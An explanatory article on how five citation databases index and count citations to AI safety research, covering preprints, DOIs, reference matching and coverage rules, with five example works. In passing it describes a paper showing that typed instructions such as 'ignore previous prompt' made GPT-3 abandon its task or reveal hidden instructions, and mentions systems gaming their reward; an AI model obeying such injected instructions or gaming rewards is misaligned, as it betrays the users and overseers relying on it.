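# How citation databases differ in their coverage of AI safety research

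## How a citation gets counted, and the forms in which AI safety work appears

A citation database catalogues research documents and records which ones cite which others. The idea dates from 1963, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations, as Borrego and Urbano recount in *OpenAlex* (2025). That index became part of Web of Science, which had little competition until 2004, when the publisher Elsevier launched Scopus and Google launched Google Scholar. Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, followed in 2015, and OpenAlex, a free database run by a nonprofit, in 2022. The five often give different citation counts for the same paper.

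Databases disagree partly because they differ in what they treat as a single item. Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review, most often on the free repository arXiv. The same research may appear again at a workshop, and again at a conference. These are all versions of one work. A single entry in a database, called a record, may stand for the whole work or for only one version. Waltman and van Eck, in *The preprint revolution*, call a preprint and its journal article a "publication family". When people ask how many citations a paper has, they usually mean citations to the whole family.

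People count citations because authors are supposed to cite what they built on. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and colleagues, 2025) describes citations as the way scholars attribute credit and connect their independent work, and Garfield's index let readers trace influence from one study to the next. But even a complete count would leave a lot out. A citation in a rebuttal adds as much as one in a paper that extends the result. Someone who picks up a method from a colleague or a code library may cite nobody. When research influences a decision, there is often no bibliography to record it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra wrote her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive at the request of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. If the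 report moved any of that money, no citation database would show it. Much of the argument about the report has also taken place on blogs, including Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compared the report's forecasts with newer data years later.

### Four steps from a bibliography to a count

Take an invented entry in the bibliography of an equally invented workshop paper, which its author posted on arXiv in 2020:

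> T. Okafor and M. Lindqvist. Reward tampering in small grid worlds. arXiv preprint, 2019.

For Okafor and Lindqvist's count to go up by one, four things have to happen.

1. The database indexes the citing document, here the workshop paper.
2. The database obtains that document's bibliography and reads it.
3. The database matches the entry to its own record of the cited work.
4. The database includes the resulting link in the count it displays.

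If a database has no record of the workshop paper, Okafor and Lindqvist lose the citation, as does everyone else in its bibliography. This can happen to ordinary papers. In a November post on OpenAlex's community message board, Miura (2025) calculated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from OpenAlex, with the gaps concentrated between 2007 and 2021. Most other preprint servers had coverage above 98% where identifiers were available. This is one user's calculation, and OpenAlex may have filled the gap since. Those years include much of the early technical literature on AI safety, so the gap would affect the papers most likely to cite the field's founding documents.

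The second step fails when the database has a record of the workshop paper, with its title and author, but the record's reference list is empty. Publishers can send an article's references to Crossref, a nonprofit registry of scholarly documents, and databases can take them from there. Otherwise somebody has to extract the list from the PDF or the web page. In November 2025, Borrego and Urbano found that 173.5 million of OpenAlex's 271.3 million standard records (64%) had no references. That figure overstates the failure, since OpenAlex also holds datasets, library guides and editorials, many of which cite nothing. But the group also includes documents that do have references, such as its most cited item, the manual for the statistical language R, which lists nine. Waltman and van Eck spot-checked five databases, including Scopus and Web of Science, in February 2023 and found that preprint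 records often lacked a reference list.

Errors at this step can also add citations. Borrego and Urbano report a 2024 study of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references deposited with Crossref did not appear in the articles. Databases that relied on Crossref copied the false references.

The third step is reference matching, which Crossref's *Reference matching* defines as finding the identifier of the document that a reference names. It goes wrong when the database has no record of the cited work, when its record is incomplete or mistaken, or when the reference itself is garbled. In an example from Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex kept five of an article's nine references. It lost three documents from the U.S. Department of Education and a monograph, although it had a record of the monograph.

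How much evidence does a match need? The tool that Guenci and colleagues built for OpenCitations, a nonprofit index of citation links, makes this unusually easy to see, because it scores each candidate by points:

| Field that agrees | Points |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier (DOI) | 15 |
| Title, exactly | 14 |
| Pages | 8 |
| First author | 7 |
| Volume | 3 |
| Year, exactly | 1 |

The tool accepts a candidate at 26 points out of 48, and also accepts near misses down to about 23. The invented entry has a title, a first author and a year. Even if all three match the record perfectly, it scores only 22 points and the tool rejects it. A preprint has no volume or page range, so without a DOI it cannot reach the threshold, even if the citing author typed the entry correctly. With a DOI, the invented entry would score 37.

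Other databases have their own rules, and some are surely more favorable to preprints. Still, this tool missed many matches when it was tested. Guenci and colleagues tried it on the Crossref reference lists of 100 papers, counting as correct the references whose DOIs they could confirm in OpenCitations. Its recall, the share of real matches that it found, was 58% when it did not search by DOI and 69% when it did. Its precision, the share of its matches that were right, was 100%, but that number deserves little weight because the test registered an error only if the tool returned a DOI that was absent from OpenCitations' collection, where the tool looks for its matches. A link to the wrong paper inside the collection would not have been counted as an error. The sample also covered 27 disciplines and contained few preprints, so recall would probably be lower for AI safety bibliographies.

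At the fourth step, the database has the link but leaves it out of the total. According to Waltman and van Eck, Scopus had begun to index preprints by February 2023, but its citation statistics ignored citations from them. If Scopus had indexed the workshop paper only as a preprint, that paper's citation would not add to Okafor and Lindqvist's total. A database may also count a citing paper twice if the paper has both a preprint record and a published record.

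Each of the four losses lowers the count by one, so the count alone doesn't show which one occurred. A reader can find the cause by searching the database for the citing paper and comparing the reference list in its record with the list in the PDF. If the paper is missing, the first step failed. An empty reference list points to the second. If only the one entry is absent, or is there without a link, the matching failed. If the link is there but the total still omits it, the cause is a counting rule.

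Citation counts can also change without new research. Crossref's *Retrieving identifiers for deposited references* explains that the registry stores references it cannot match and periodically tries to match them again, so a work can gain citations from papers that are years old. A count therefore comes from a snapshot, the state of a database on a given date, and means little without that date.

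### DOIs, and the works that lack them

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent identifier for a document. It has a prefix that belongs to the publisher and a suffix that identifies the individual item (openRxiv, *Understanding DOIs for preprints*, 2025). A DOI still leads to the document when the web address changes, if the publisher keeps the registration up to date. It also lets matching software compare a single string instead of half a dozen unreliable fields. Having a DOI does not mean that a document has been peer reviewed.

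Publishers and repositories get their DOIs through registration agencies. The two relevant here are Crossref, which mainly serves scholarly publishers, and DataCite, which many data and document repositories use. DataCite (2025) reports that it registered its 100 millionth DOI that October. The biology preprint server bioRxiv registers its papers with Crossref, while arXiv registers with DataCite. Crossref's public lookup service returns an error for any DOI that another agency issued, so software that consults only Crossref will find preprints on bioRxiv but miss AI safety preprints on arXiv.

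arXiv came to DOIs late. It began to assign them automatically in January 2022, three decades after it opened, and then set about adding them to the roughly two million papers it already held. Each one consists of the prefix 10.48550 followed by the paper's arXiv identifier. If the authors upload a revision, the DOI stays the same and leads to the newest text.

The late start matters a good deal for older safety papers. A 2016 preprint may have a DOI today, but papers that cited it in 2018 could not have included one. To match those citations, a database has to use titles and author names, or the arXiv identifier if the citing author gave it and the database can process it.

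A DOI doesn't identify a work in the sense used above either, because it may belong to only one version. An author can register a manuscript through DataCite while the publisher registers the finished article through Crossref, and Crossref's *DOIs unambiguously and persistently identify published, trustworthy, citable online scholarly literature* treats both as legitimate. Two bibliographies can then correctly cite the same research under different DOIs.

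### Five works in five forms

AI safety research comes out in more forms than most fields use, and five well-known works cover most of the range.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, such as a system gaming its own reward. The paper went up on arXiv on 21 June 2016, and Olah announced it the next day on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). A second version of the paper followed on 25 July. It seems to have no journal or conference version. Its arXiv record gives no journal reference, Google's publication list has it as an arXiv preprint, and the computer science bibliography dblp files it under CoRR, dblp's label for arXiv papers. A database that leaves out arXiv therefore has no record of the paper.

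The second example has the form that databases handle best, a preprint followed by a paper at a major conference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. They posted the paper on arXiv on 12 June 2017, and it then appeared in the proceedings of that year's NeurIPS (then called NIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. The versions differ slightly. People gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions according to the arXiv abstract, and on "about 0.1%" according to the proceedings.

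Even here, the page numbers conflict. The conference's own metadata for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives pages 4299 to 4307, while the bibliography site researchr gives 4302 to 4310. Under the OpenCitations scoring, this three-page difference would reduce the score of an entry that had no DOI but matched on everything else from 33 points to 25, and the entry would be accepted only because the scoring allows for near misses. If the citing author had also left out the volume number, the citation would not be counted.

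Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that simple typed instructions could make the language model GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions. They posted the paper on arXiv on 17 November 2022, by which time arXiv was assigning DOIs automatically. They also presented it at the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, where, according to the company AE Studio, it won the best paper award. The arXiv record mentions the workshop only in the free-text comments field, but the site ML Anthology lists the paper under NeurIPS workshops.

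Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on its own website in December 2021, and the article never went through a repository or a conference. It offers a way to reverse-engineer small language models. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index page for the series, Anthropic labels it a "paper" and some of the shorter pieces "note", but those labels are the company's own. Putting up a web page doesn't create a DOI, volume or page numbers. A bibliography entry for the article has the same 22-point ceiling as the invented entry.

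Cotra's report on AI timelines is further still from a conventional publication. She wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. She made it public on 18 September 2020 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), which linked to a Google Drive folder. She asked readers not to share it widely in short form, because the numbers were still changing and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The research group Epoch AI later described it as more than 200 pages long and "still just a draft".

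The report goes by several titles. The forum post is called "Draft report on AI timelines". The AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) calls the report "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors", Open Philanthropy changed "from" to "with" in an October 2024 reading list, and Epoch AI shortened "transformative AI" to "TAI". Software may match titles that differ by a preposition, but it can't tell from the words alone that "Draft report on AI timelines" and "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors" refer to the same document.

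## What Scopus and Web of Science count

Scopus, owned by Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, are subscription databases. Both companies evaluate whole journals and conference proceedings, then index the papers in those they accept. A paper that exists only on arXiv can't get into the main collection of either database. Both companies now hold arXiv preprints separately from the main collection, but the two companies' rules for preprints differ.

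### How the two companies choose sources

An outside board of researchers and librarians decides which journals and conference series enter Scopus. According to Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide*, a journal must have peer review with a public description of the process, a regular publication schedule, English titles and abstracts, a public ethics statement, and an ISSN (the serial number of a continuing publication) before the board will consider it. The board then weighs factors such as the editors' standing and how often other Scopus papers cite the journal. As of March 2023, the guide reported about 3,500 suggested titles a year. About 51% met the minimum requirements, and the board accepted about 48% of those. Elsevier's overview page, *Scopus Content*, put the two rates at 33% and 50% in November 2026, which means the share of suggestions accepted fell from about one in four to about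 one in six.

People who aren't publishers can do little to fill a gap in Scopus's coverage. Under the 2023 guide, librarians, editors and publishers could all suggest titles, but by August 2026 *Can I suggest new titles to be indexed in Scopus?* directed everyone except publishers to take the request to the title's publisher.

Scopus includes conference papers, so a field that publishes at conferences can still be covered. It evaluates a conference series with an ISSN the same way as a journal. It can also add a single volume that has an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, and some conference papers are included through special issues of journals. Scopus accepts only full papers, not abstracts. In March 2023 it held about 11.7 million conference papers, over 12% of the database. Elsevier concentrates on fields that rely on conference papers, including computer science.

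Clarivate's *Editorial selection process* states that in-house editors apply 28 criteria to journals and 26 to conference proceedings before admitting them to the Core Collection, the main part of Web of Science. Only publishers that Clarivate has accepted as partners can submit proceedings, according to its *Conference proceedings citation index evaluation process and selection criteria*. The editors assess every volume separately, so a conference admitted one year may be left out the next. They also give priority to conferences from the current and previous year. If a volume isn't submitted in time, it may never be included, although Clarivate will consider exceptions to complete its coverage.

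### arXiv papers in Scopus

Scopus includes preprints posted since 2017. Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?* sets out how it treats them:

- Preprints appear in author profiles, but only for authors who already have peer-reviewed publications in Scopus.
- Scopus captures neither the citations that a preprint makes nor those that it receives.
- Scopus doesn't link a preprint to the final version. The two sit side by side as separate records.
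- All metrics exclude preprints, including publication counts, citation counts and the h-index (the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each).

The rule on citations is the one that most reduces coverage of AI safety research. A paper that appears only on arXiv has no citation count in Scopus, even if many conference papers cite it. Scopus counts the references in a preprint only if the preprint later appears at a conference or in a journal that Scopus covers.

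Elsevier includes preprints in Scopus only from 2017 onward because it wants them to show what an author is working on now. It also argues that most older preprints have either become articles by now or never will. The cutoff is reasonable for most fields, but it excludes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 preprint that was never formally published and is one of the founding documents of AI safety research.

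These rules appear to hold in 2026. Elsevier last revised the help page in August 2024, and it was still online in August 2026. Some of its details are out of date. It names four preprint servers and about 600,000 preprints, while *Scopus Content* listed seven servers and more than two million documents in November 2026. But Elsevier still keeps preprints out of the main data. *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*, updated in February 2026, excludes them from the bulk files that Elsevier licenses to analysts, and Imperial College London's library guide shows them under a separate tab of the search results. The rule on linking is the most likely to change, since Elsevier wrote that it was evaluating links between preprints and their published versions.

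### Web of Science's separate preprint index

The Core Collection contains no preprints. They are in a separate database on the same platform, the Preprint Citation Index, which launched in February 2023 with nearly two million preprints from five repositories (Clarivate, 2023). Its arXiv papers go back to 1991, much further than the preprints in Scopus. According to Clarivate's help page, *Preprint Citation Index*, the records include cited references, and preprints and their published versions link to each other. A paper that is only on arXiv can therefore have a citation count on the Web of Science platform but not in Scopus.

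Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index* explains that Times Cited, the standard citation count in the Core Collection, excludes citations from preprints. A search across all Web of Science databases also leaves out preprints unless the user includes them. At launch, an article's record had a link to the preprints that cited it but no count of them. The help page, which describes a larger collection of about 2.5 million preprints, lists separate counts for citations from preprints alone, from all databases without preprints, and from all databases with them. One paper can therefore have several correct citation counts in Web of Science, so a figure labelled only "Web of Science" is ambiguous.

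The evidence that preprints are still outside the Web of Science Core Collection in 2026 is weaker than the evidence for Scopus. Clarivate's launch article was still online in 2026, but companies seldom revise launch articles, and the help page has no date. Neither page indicates that preprints have since been added. Anyone about to publish a count can check by searching the Core Collection for a well-known paper that exists only on arXiv.

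### Which years of the main venues they cover

The count for a published safety paper depends on the venue and the year. Besides NeurIPS, the usual venues include ICML and ICLR, the two other large machine learning conferences; AAAI, an older general AI conference; and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022.

| Venue | Scopus | Core Collection |
|---|---|---|
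| NeurIPS | 1997–2005, 2007, 2012–2024 | Not established |
| ICML | 2013 and 2018–2025, for the series that publishes it | Not established |
| ICLR | 2018 as a single volume; other years not established | Not established |
| AAAI | 2023–2025; earlier years not established | Not established |
| TMLR | Approved January 2025; first year covered not established | Applied in 2024; outcome not established |

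The Scopus years for NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI come from Conference Lists' *Scopus Indexed Conferences List*, a third-party copy of Elsevier's source list that runs into 2025. A year's proceedings missing from this list may still be in Scopus, because the database can hold them under a one-off title. According to Elsevier's coverage guide, Elsevier's title list left out about 9,000 of the 52,400 titles in the database in 2023.

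The ICML row may also overstate Scopus's coverage. ICML papers appear in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, a series that includes the proceedings of many conferences, so Scopus could have indexed other volumes from a given year but not ICML's.

ICLR has an ISBN for each year from 2017 to 2025 but no ISSN, so under Elsevier's rules it can enter Scopus only as single volumes. At least one volume, for 2018, has been included. Selçuk University's *6th International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR 2018* reproduces data from SCImago, a ranking service that draws on Scopus, and the 2020 figures show 293 papers with 7,953 citations.

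The editors of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) applied to Scopus and Web of Science in mid-2024, after several authors had asked them to. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) points out that publications outside these databases may not "count" for researchers at some institutions. Scopus approved the journal on 14 January 2025, while the Web of Science application was still pending. TMLR had published more than 1,735 papers by then, and it is unclear whether Scopus added them retroactively.

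No Core Collection coverage years can be given for any of the four conferences, and the Scopus years are a poor guide to them. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) describes limited overlap between the two databases' proceedings, with each covering many that the other lacks. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) cites a 2014 study by Michels and Fu that found gaps in Web of Science's coverage of important conferences. Clarivate may have filled those gaps since. Clarivate judges each volume separately, so the only dependable test is to search for a few known papers from each relevant year.

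### Finding citations to works without a full record

Both databases store many more citations than they count. When they index a paper, they keep its whole bibliography, including entries for works they have no full record of.

Scopus turns these entries into "secondary documents". In March 2023 it had about 227 million of them, against 90.6 million full records. Some are works that Scopus doesn't cover, and others are references too incomplete or inaccurate to match with certainty, according to *What are Scopus secondary documents?*. They appear under a separate tab above the search results. In an example from Erasmus University Rotterdam's library guide, an ordinary search for Banerjee and Duflo's book *Good Economics for Hard Times* gives no exact result, but the secondary documents lead to papers that cite it. Because uncertain matches also become secondary documents, some citations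 of a fully indexed paper may be listed there instead of under its full record.

The equivalent tool in Web of Science is the cited reference search, which searches bibliographies directly. Clarivate says it covers more than a billion references, all searchable whether or not the database indexes the cited work. The National Institute of Education's *Using Cited References Search in Web of Science* notes that the search also finds references with a wrong author, title or year. But one work can appear as several entries, which the user has to find and add together. A Clarivate quick guide recommends using wildcards in the author and title fields and checking for variants before ending the search.

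The standard counts leave out these citations because the counts are attached to full records. The "Cited by" column in Scopus, which *How do I work with document search results?* defines as citations from other documents in Scopus, can only appear beside a record. Clarivate's *Citation Reports* also restricts its totals to citations of indexed works and recommends a cited reference search for the rest. Large studies are especially likely to miss these citations because Elsevier's bulk files leave out both secondary documents and preprints.

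Secondary documents in Scopus and cited reference searches of the Web of Science Core Collection both miss some citations, because they start from the bibliographies of indexed documents. Scopus doesn't capture the citations that preprints make. If an arXiv-only paper cites Cotra's report on AI timelines, that citation won't appear in either.

### The five example works under these rules

The table gives what the rules imply for each work. A search could still turn up an exception.

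| Work | Standard count in Scopus | Elsewhere in Scopus | Standard count in the Core Collection | Elsewhere in Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None | Secondary documents | None | Preprint Citation Index, cited reference search |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Yes | Separate preprint record, without a count | Only if Clarivate admitted the 2017 NeurIPS volume | Preprint Citation Index, cited reference search |
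| *Ignore Previous Prompt* | None | Preprint record if an author qualifies, secondary documents | None | Preprint Citation Index, cited reference search |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | None | Secondary documents | None | Cited reference search |
| Cotra's report on AI timelines | None | Secondary documents, under several titles | None | Cited reference search, under several titles |

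Only the paper by Christiano and colleagues should have a standard citation count in Scopus, and even that count may be too low because many bibliographies cite the arXiv version. Elsevier's rules don't make clear whether Scopus credits those references to the conference record or leaves them among the secondary documents.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was posted about six months too early for Scopus to include it, even as a preprint. Web of Science's preprint index probably includes it, with a citation count.

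*Ignore Previous Prompt* is recent enough for Scopus, but the main NeurIPS proceedings don't include workshop papers, even those that win a best paper award at the workshop. Scopus shows the preprint only if Perez or Ribeiro already had a peer-reviewed publication there, so it could leave out their paper but include the same text by an established professor.

### What selection gains and what it costs

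The argument for these databases is that they count citations only from vetted sources. If someone posts a few weak papers online that cite their own work, those citations don't count in Scopus or the Core Collection unless the papers get into an approved publication. Elsevier also re-evaluates journals after admitting them, and Clarivate can remove a proceedings volume if it later finds major flaws.

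Selection should also make records cleaner. To pass, a proceedings volume must give Clarivate's editors every author's name and affiliation, full references in Roman script, and page numbers, paper numbers or DOIs. These details make references easier to match.

Both databases still contain errors. SCImago's data list ICLR 2018 under Computer Science Applications, Education, and Linguistics and Language, presumably because of the words "learning" and "representations" in its name. A search restricted to the artificial intelligence category would therefore miss one of the field's largest conferences. Bibliometricians have been documenting other errors in both databases for years. *Uncontrolled source titles* (2026), which looks at how Scopus handles three of the best-known scientific journals, cites earlier work on duplicate records and on journals whose paper counts differ between the two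 databases.

Vetting leaves four of the five AI safety examples without a standard citation count, though it would exclude little important work in a field where nearly all of it ends up in journals. Researchers who submit to conferences keep their citations, while those at laboratories and nonprofits who publish on their own websites lose them. A ranking by standard counts therefore partly measures where people chose to publish, and reviews of safety research that begin by searching these databases have the same bias.

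The two databases are more useful for the narrower question of how often vetted literature cites a given work. A cited reference search in the Core Collection can answer that for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or Cotra's report, because only the citing papers need to have passed Clarivate's screening.

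## What Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex count

Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are free to search, and none requires a board to approve a journal or conference before including its papers. A paper that exists only on arXiv can have an ordinary citation count in all three, and its references can add to other papers' counts. Software does most of the work that editors and librarians do for Scopus and Web of Science. These three databases therefore cover AI safety research much more widely, but with less checking of the papers and citations they include.

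### Google Scholar crawls the web

Google Scholar finds papers with programs that follow links and download the pages and files they reach, as Google does for web pages. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author can put a PDF on a personal website, link to it from a list of publications, and expect it to appear in Google Scholar within several weeks. The PDF needs a title in large type, the authors' names below it, and a section at the end headed "References" or "Bibliography", but it doesn't need a DOI, a publisher or peer review.

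Under Google Scholar's guidelines, technical reports, drafts and dissertations qualify, but news articles and editorials don't. The host site must consist mainly of scholarly articles and show at least the full abstract without a login. Each paper needs its own web address and a file no larger than 5 MB. A laboratory's website of long technical articles could meet these conditions more easily than a shared folder or a general discussion forum.

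The software then identifies each paper's title, author and date, which a website can label in its code. Without those labels, the software guesses from the layout and takes the largest text at the top of the first page as the title. It also reads the reference list, which should contain numbered, formal citations without commentary. Google warns that nobody enters or corrects these references by hand. Updates to a paper already in the index usually take six to nine months, and can take several years on very large sites.

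Google Scholar groups the versions of a work and combines their citations, according to its *Publisher Support* page, so its counts usually cover all versions of a work.

### Semantic Scholar reads PDFs

Semantic Scholar drew on more than 50 sources as of January 2023, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers that had agreements with the Allen Institute, and the institute's own web crawler, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). Most sources sent updates daily.

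These sources typically supply a title, authors, a venue and a date, often with a link to a PDF. Semantic Scholar takes the bibliography from the PDF. One program extracts the text, a second marks regions of the page such as paragraphs and tables, and a third labels stretches of text as titles, author names or bibliography entries. The system then splits each entry into its parts and looks for a paper with a similar title and authors.

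That last step suits AI safety research well because a title and authors can be enough for a match. A preprint without a DOI, such as the invented one by Okafor and Lindqvist, therefore has a better chance of being matched than it does in OpenCitations' tool. But approximate matching can confuse two papers by the same group that have nearly the same title.

Semantic Scholar also labels some citations "highly influential", which partly addresses the complaint that a passing mention counts as much as a citation to work the paper relies on. As of 2023, the label required that the citing and cited papers have no author in common. The citing paper also had to cite the work at least three times without other papers beside it, use wording such as "build upon" or "inspired by", or refer to a table or figure in the citing sentence. These rules of thumb could miss a citation that builds on a paper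 without using one of the expected phrases, or include one from a critic who compares results in a table.

In January 2023, Semantic Scholar held 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links. By November 2025, *Semantic Scholar API* listed 214 million papers and 2.49 billion links. The 2023 breakdown by field included 9.7 million computer science papers, but another 60 million papers had no field, so a search restricted to computer science could have missed relevant work.

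### OpenAlex combines other databases' records

OpenAlex began with the last open dataset from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft discontinued in 2021. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, it now takes records from sources including Crossref, DataCite, PubMed, arXiv and thousands of institutional repositories. It tries to match each incoming record to a work it already has. If it finds a match, it adds the new information to that work. Otherwise, it may create a new one.

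When OpenAlex creates a record, it copies the work's reference list from Crossref or another supplier. If the supplier sent no references and the work is open access, OpenAlex can extract them from the PDF. It then matches each reference by DOI, or by title and other details if there is no DOI. OpenAlex's *Citations* calls DOI matching "highly reliable" and the alternative "less reliable". OpenAlex drops references to works it has no record of, which especially affects nonprofit reports and web articles.

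Semantic Scholar takes references mainly from the PDF, so it can miss some when a page is parsed badly. OpenAlex looks first at the references the publisher deposited, so it inherits the publisher's omissions and errors.

### What a researcher can download in 2026

The terms of access determine which database is practical for a list of hundreds or thousands of papers. In the table below, an API is an interface that lets programs request data.

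| | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk download | None | Datasets of papers, authors and citations | The whole database, about 745 GB compressed |
| API | None | Yes | Yes |
| Free use | Searches by hand | One request a second with a new key | $1 of API use a day with a key |
| Conditions on the data | Not offered for reuse in bulk | Vary by dataset; some licences bar commercial use | None (public domain) |

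Some programs collect results from Google Scholar's web pages, but they are unreliable. According to the documentation of JabRef, a reference manager with such a feature, Google Scholar may block a user's IP address after too many automated searches. Checking a few dozen works by hand on Google Scholar is realistic.

Semantic Scholar lets people use most of its API without a key, but all such users share one rate limit. A free key initially allows one request a second, so looking up 2,000 papers individually takes about 35 minutes. Under the API's terms, the data comes with separate licences, so anyone who plans to republish a dataset has to check its licence.

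OpenAlex changed its terms more than once in 2026. *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)* announced a daily allowance of 100,000 credits for users with a key and 100 for those without. OpenAlex then replaced credits with dollar prices. By August, according to *Authentication*, it again allowed basic queries without a key, with a tenth of the daily budget. Code written for OpenAlex in 2025 may therefore stop partway through a large job.

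OpenAlex's current prices are low for a project of this kind. Searches cost $1 per thousand and lookups by DOI are free, according to its *new features and usage-based pricing*. A researcher with 2,000 arXiv DOIs can retrieve all the records for free, while searching for the same papers by title would cost $2, or two days of the free allowance. Heavier users can prepay or buy one of the annual plans listed in the *Pricing Overview*, which start at $5,000.

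Anyone can also download the complete OpenAlex database without an account. OpenAlex's *Snapshot* describes free quarterly releases and daily ones for paying subscribers. A fixed copy is better for a count that others will want to reproduce, because API results can change from day to day.

### The Walden rewrite

On 4 November 2025 OpenAlex replaced the system that builds its database with a rewrite called Walden. In its launch announcement, OpenAlex (2025) promised better references and said the rewrite added about 190 million works. Borrego and Urbano put the number at 192 million. According to OpenAlex's *xpac*, the additions include everything registered with DataCite, as well as records from thousands of repositories.

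Most of the additions are datasets, or repository records that match nothing OpenAlex already had. Many contain little more than a title and an identifier. OpenAlex calls them the expansion corpus, formerly XPAC, and calls the rest of the database the core. How to leave them out depends on how a researcher gets the data:

- **API:** The default already excludes them. Adding `corpus=all` to a request for works brings them in, and `corpus=expansion` returns only them.
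- **Downloaded snapshot:** The files include them. To get the core alone, keep the works whose `is_xpac` field is false.

Older instructions use a setting named `include_xpac`. It still works, but a request that combines it with `corpus` returns an error, according to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*.

OpenAlex recommends the core for citation analysis, and it is a sensible default. However, arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, so an arXiv record that OpenAlex failed to match may be in the expansion. It is therefore worth searching both parts before concluding that OpenAlex lacks a known AI safety preprint.

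Neither part has a stable size. Meyer (2025) reported in *Walden snapshot available*, a post on OpenAlex's user forum, that the first Walden snapshot held 463 million works. A file list from June 2026 gave 510 million, but by September the total had fallen to about 476 million, presumably because OpenAlex had deleted or merged tens of millions of records. Over the same ten months, the core grew from 271 million works to about 327 million.

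Did the references improve? Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared a snapshot from September 2025 with one from February 2026, looking at journal articles published between 2018 and 2024. The number of articles rose by only 1%, from 34.9 million to 35.2 million, but the number of references rose much more for some publishers:

| Publisher | Change in articles | Change in references |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | −1.2% | +15.3% |
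| Elsevier | −0.4% | +8.0% |
| MDPI | −0.2% | +6.4% |
| Wiley | −0.5% | +2.9% |
| American Chemical Society | −0.2% | +0.2% |

Haupka's figures for the 20 largest publishers add up to an increase of about 33 million references in OpenAlex, or 5%. OpenAlex attributes the growth to better detection and parsing. Haupka didn't check a sample against the printed articles, so the figures don't show how many of the references are correct.

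The comparison of references also left out conference papers and preprints, which make up most of AI safety research. In Haupka's data, the number of works from 2018 to 2024 whose main source OpenAlex labels a conference fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. Some of that drop may be relabelling, since the number of works with a repository as their main source rose more than sixfold. Relabelling alone could sharply change a count that selects papers by conference.

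OpenAlex citation counts from before November 2025 are therefore hard to compare with later ones. If a paper's count rose by 10% that winter, new work may have cited it, or OpenAlex may have found older references it had missed. OpenAlex has taken down its tool for comparing the two versions, but it still offers the last snapshot from before Walden. Anyone who wants to separate the two effects can compare the same papers in that snapshot and the current version.

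### How much of arXiv does OpenAlex have?

Two estimates of OpenAlex's arXiv coverage differ greatly, although Chiaki Miura contributed to both. Miura reported in a forum post that arXiv papers were missing from OpenAlex. In *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) found nearly all the papers they looked for.

| | Miura | Miura and Sakata |
|---|---|---|
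| Date | 26 November 2025 | 29 July 2026 |
| OpenAlex data used | Not stated | Snapshot of 1 May, with no year given |
| Sample | arXiv papers by subject | 3.08 million preprints on six servers, 2.63 million of them on arXiv |
| Matching method | Not described | DOI |
| Missing | 24% in computer science, 37% in quantitative biology, 74% in astrophysics | 2.2% overall, 2.6% on arXiv |

The difference in samples can't explain this. Miura and Sakata failed to match about 68,000 arXiv preprints across all subjects. Even if all of those were in computer science, they would make up less than 24% of the subject, because arXiv has far more than 284,000 computer science papers.

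The later paper probably used the older data, so the two estimates are weak evidence that OpenAlex filled the gap between November 2025 and July 2026. Miura and Sakata describe OpenAlex as covering over 240 million works and expect their snapshot to include most updates up to the end of 2024. Both details fit a snapshot from May 2025 much better than one from May 2026, when a snapshot held roughly twice as many records. If so, the high estimate describes the database before Walden, and the low one may describe it three weeks after. Walden could have dropped arXiv records or moved them into the expansion, where a default search would not find them.

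The gap could also arise because OpenAlex merges records that it identifies as the same work. If it merges a preprint with the journal article and keeps the journal's DOI, a search for the arXiv DOI would find nothing, even though the work is listed under the journal's DOI. This would fit the pattern across subjects, because astrophysicists publish most of their preprints in journals, and astrophysics had by far the largest gap.

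Miura suspected that arXiv's late adoption of DOIs was the cause, since the missing papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021. That may be part of the cause, but OpenAlex had more than 1.2 million arXiv records from before 2022, so the lack of an early DOI didn't generally keep papers out.

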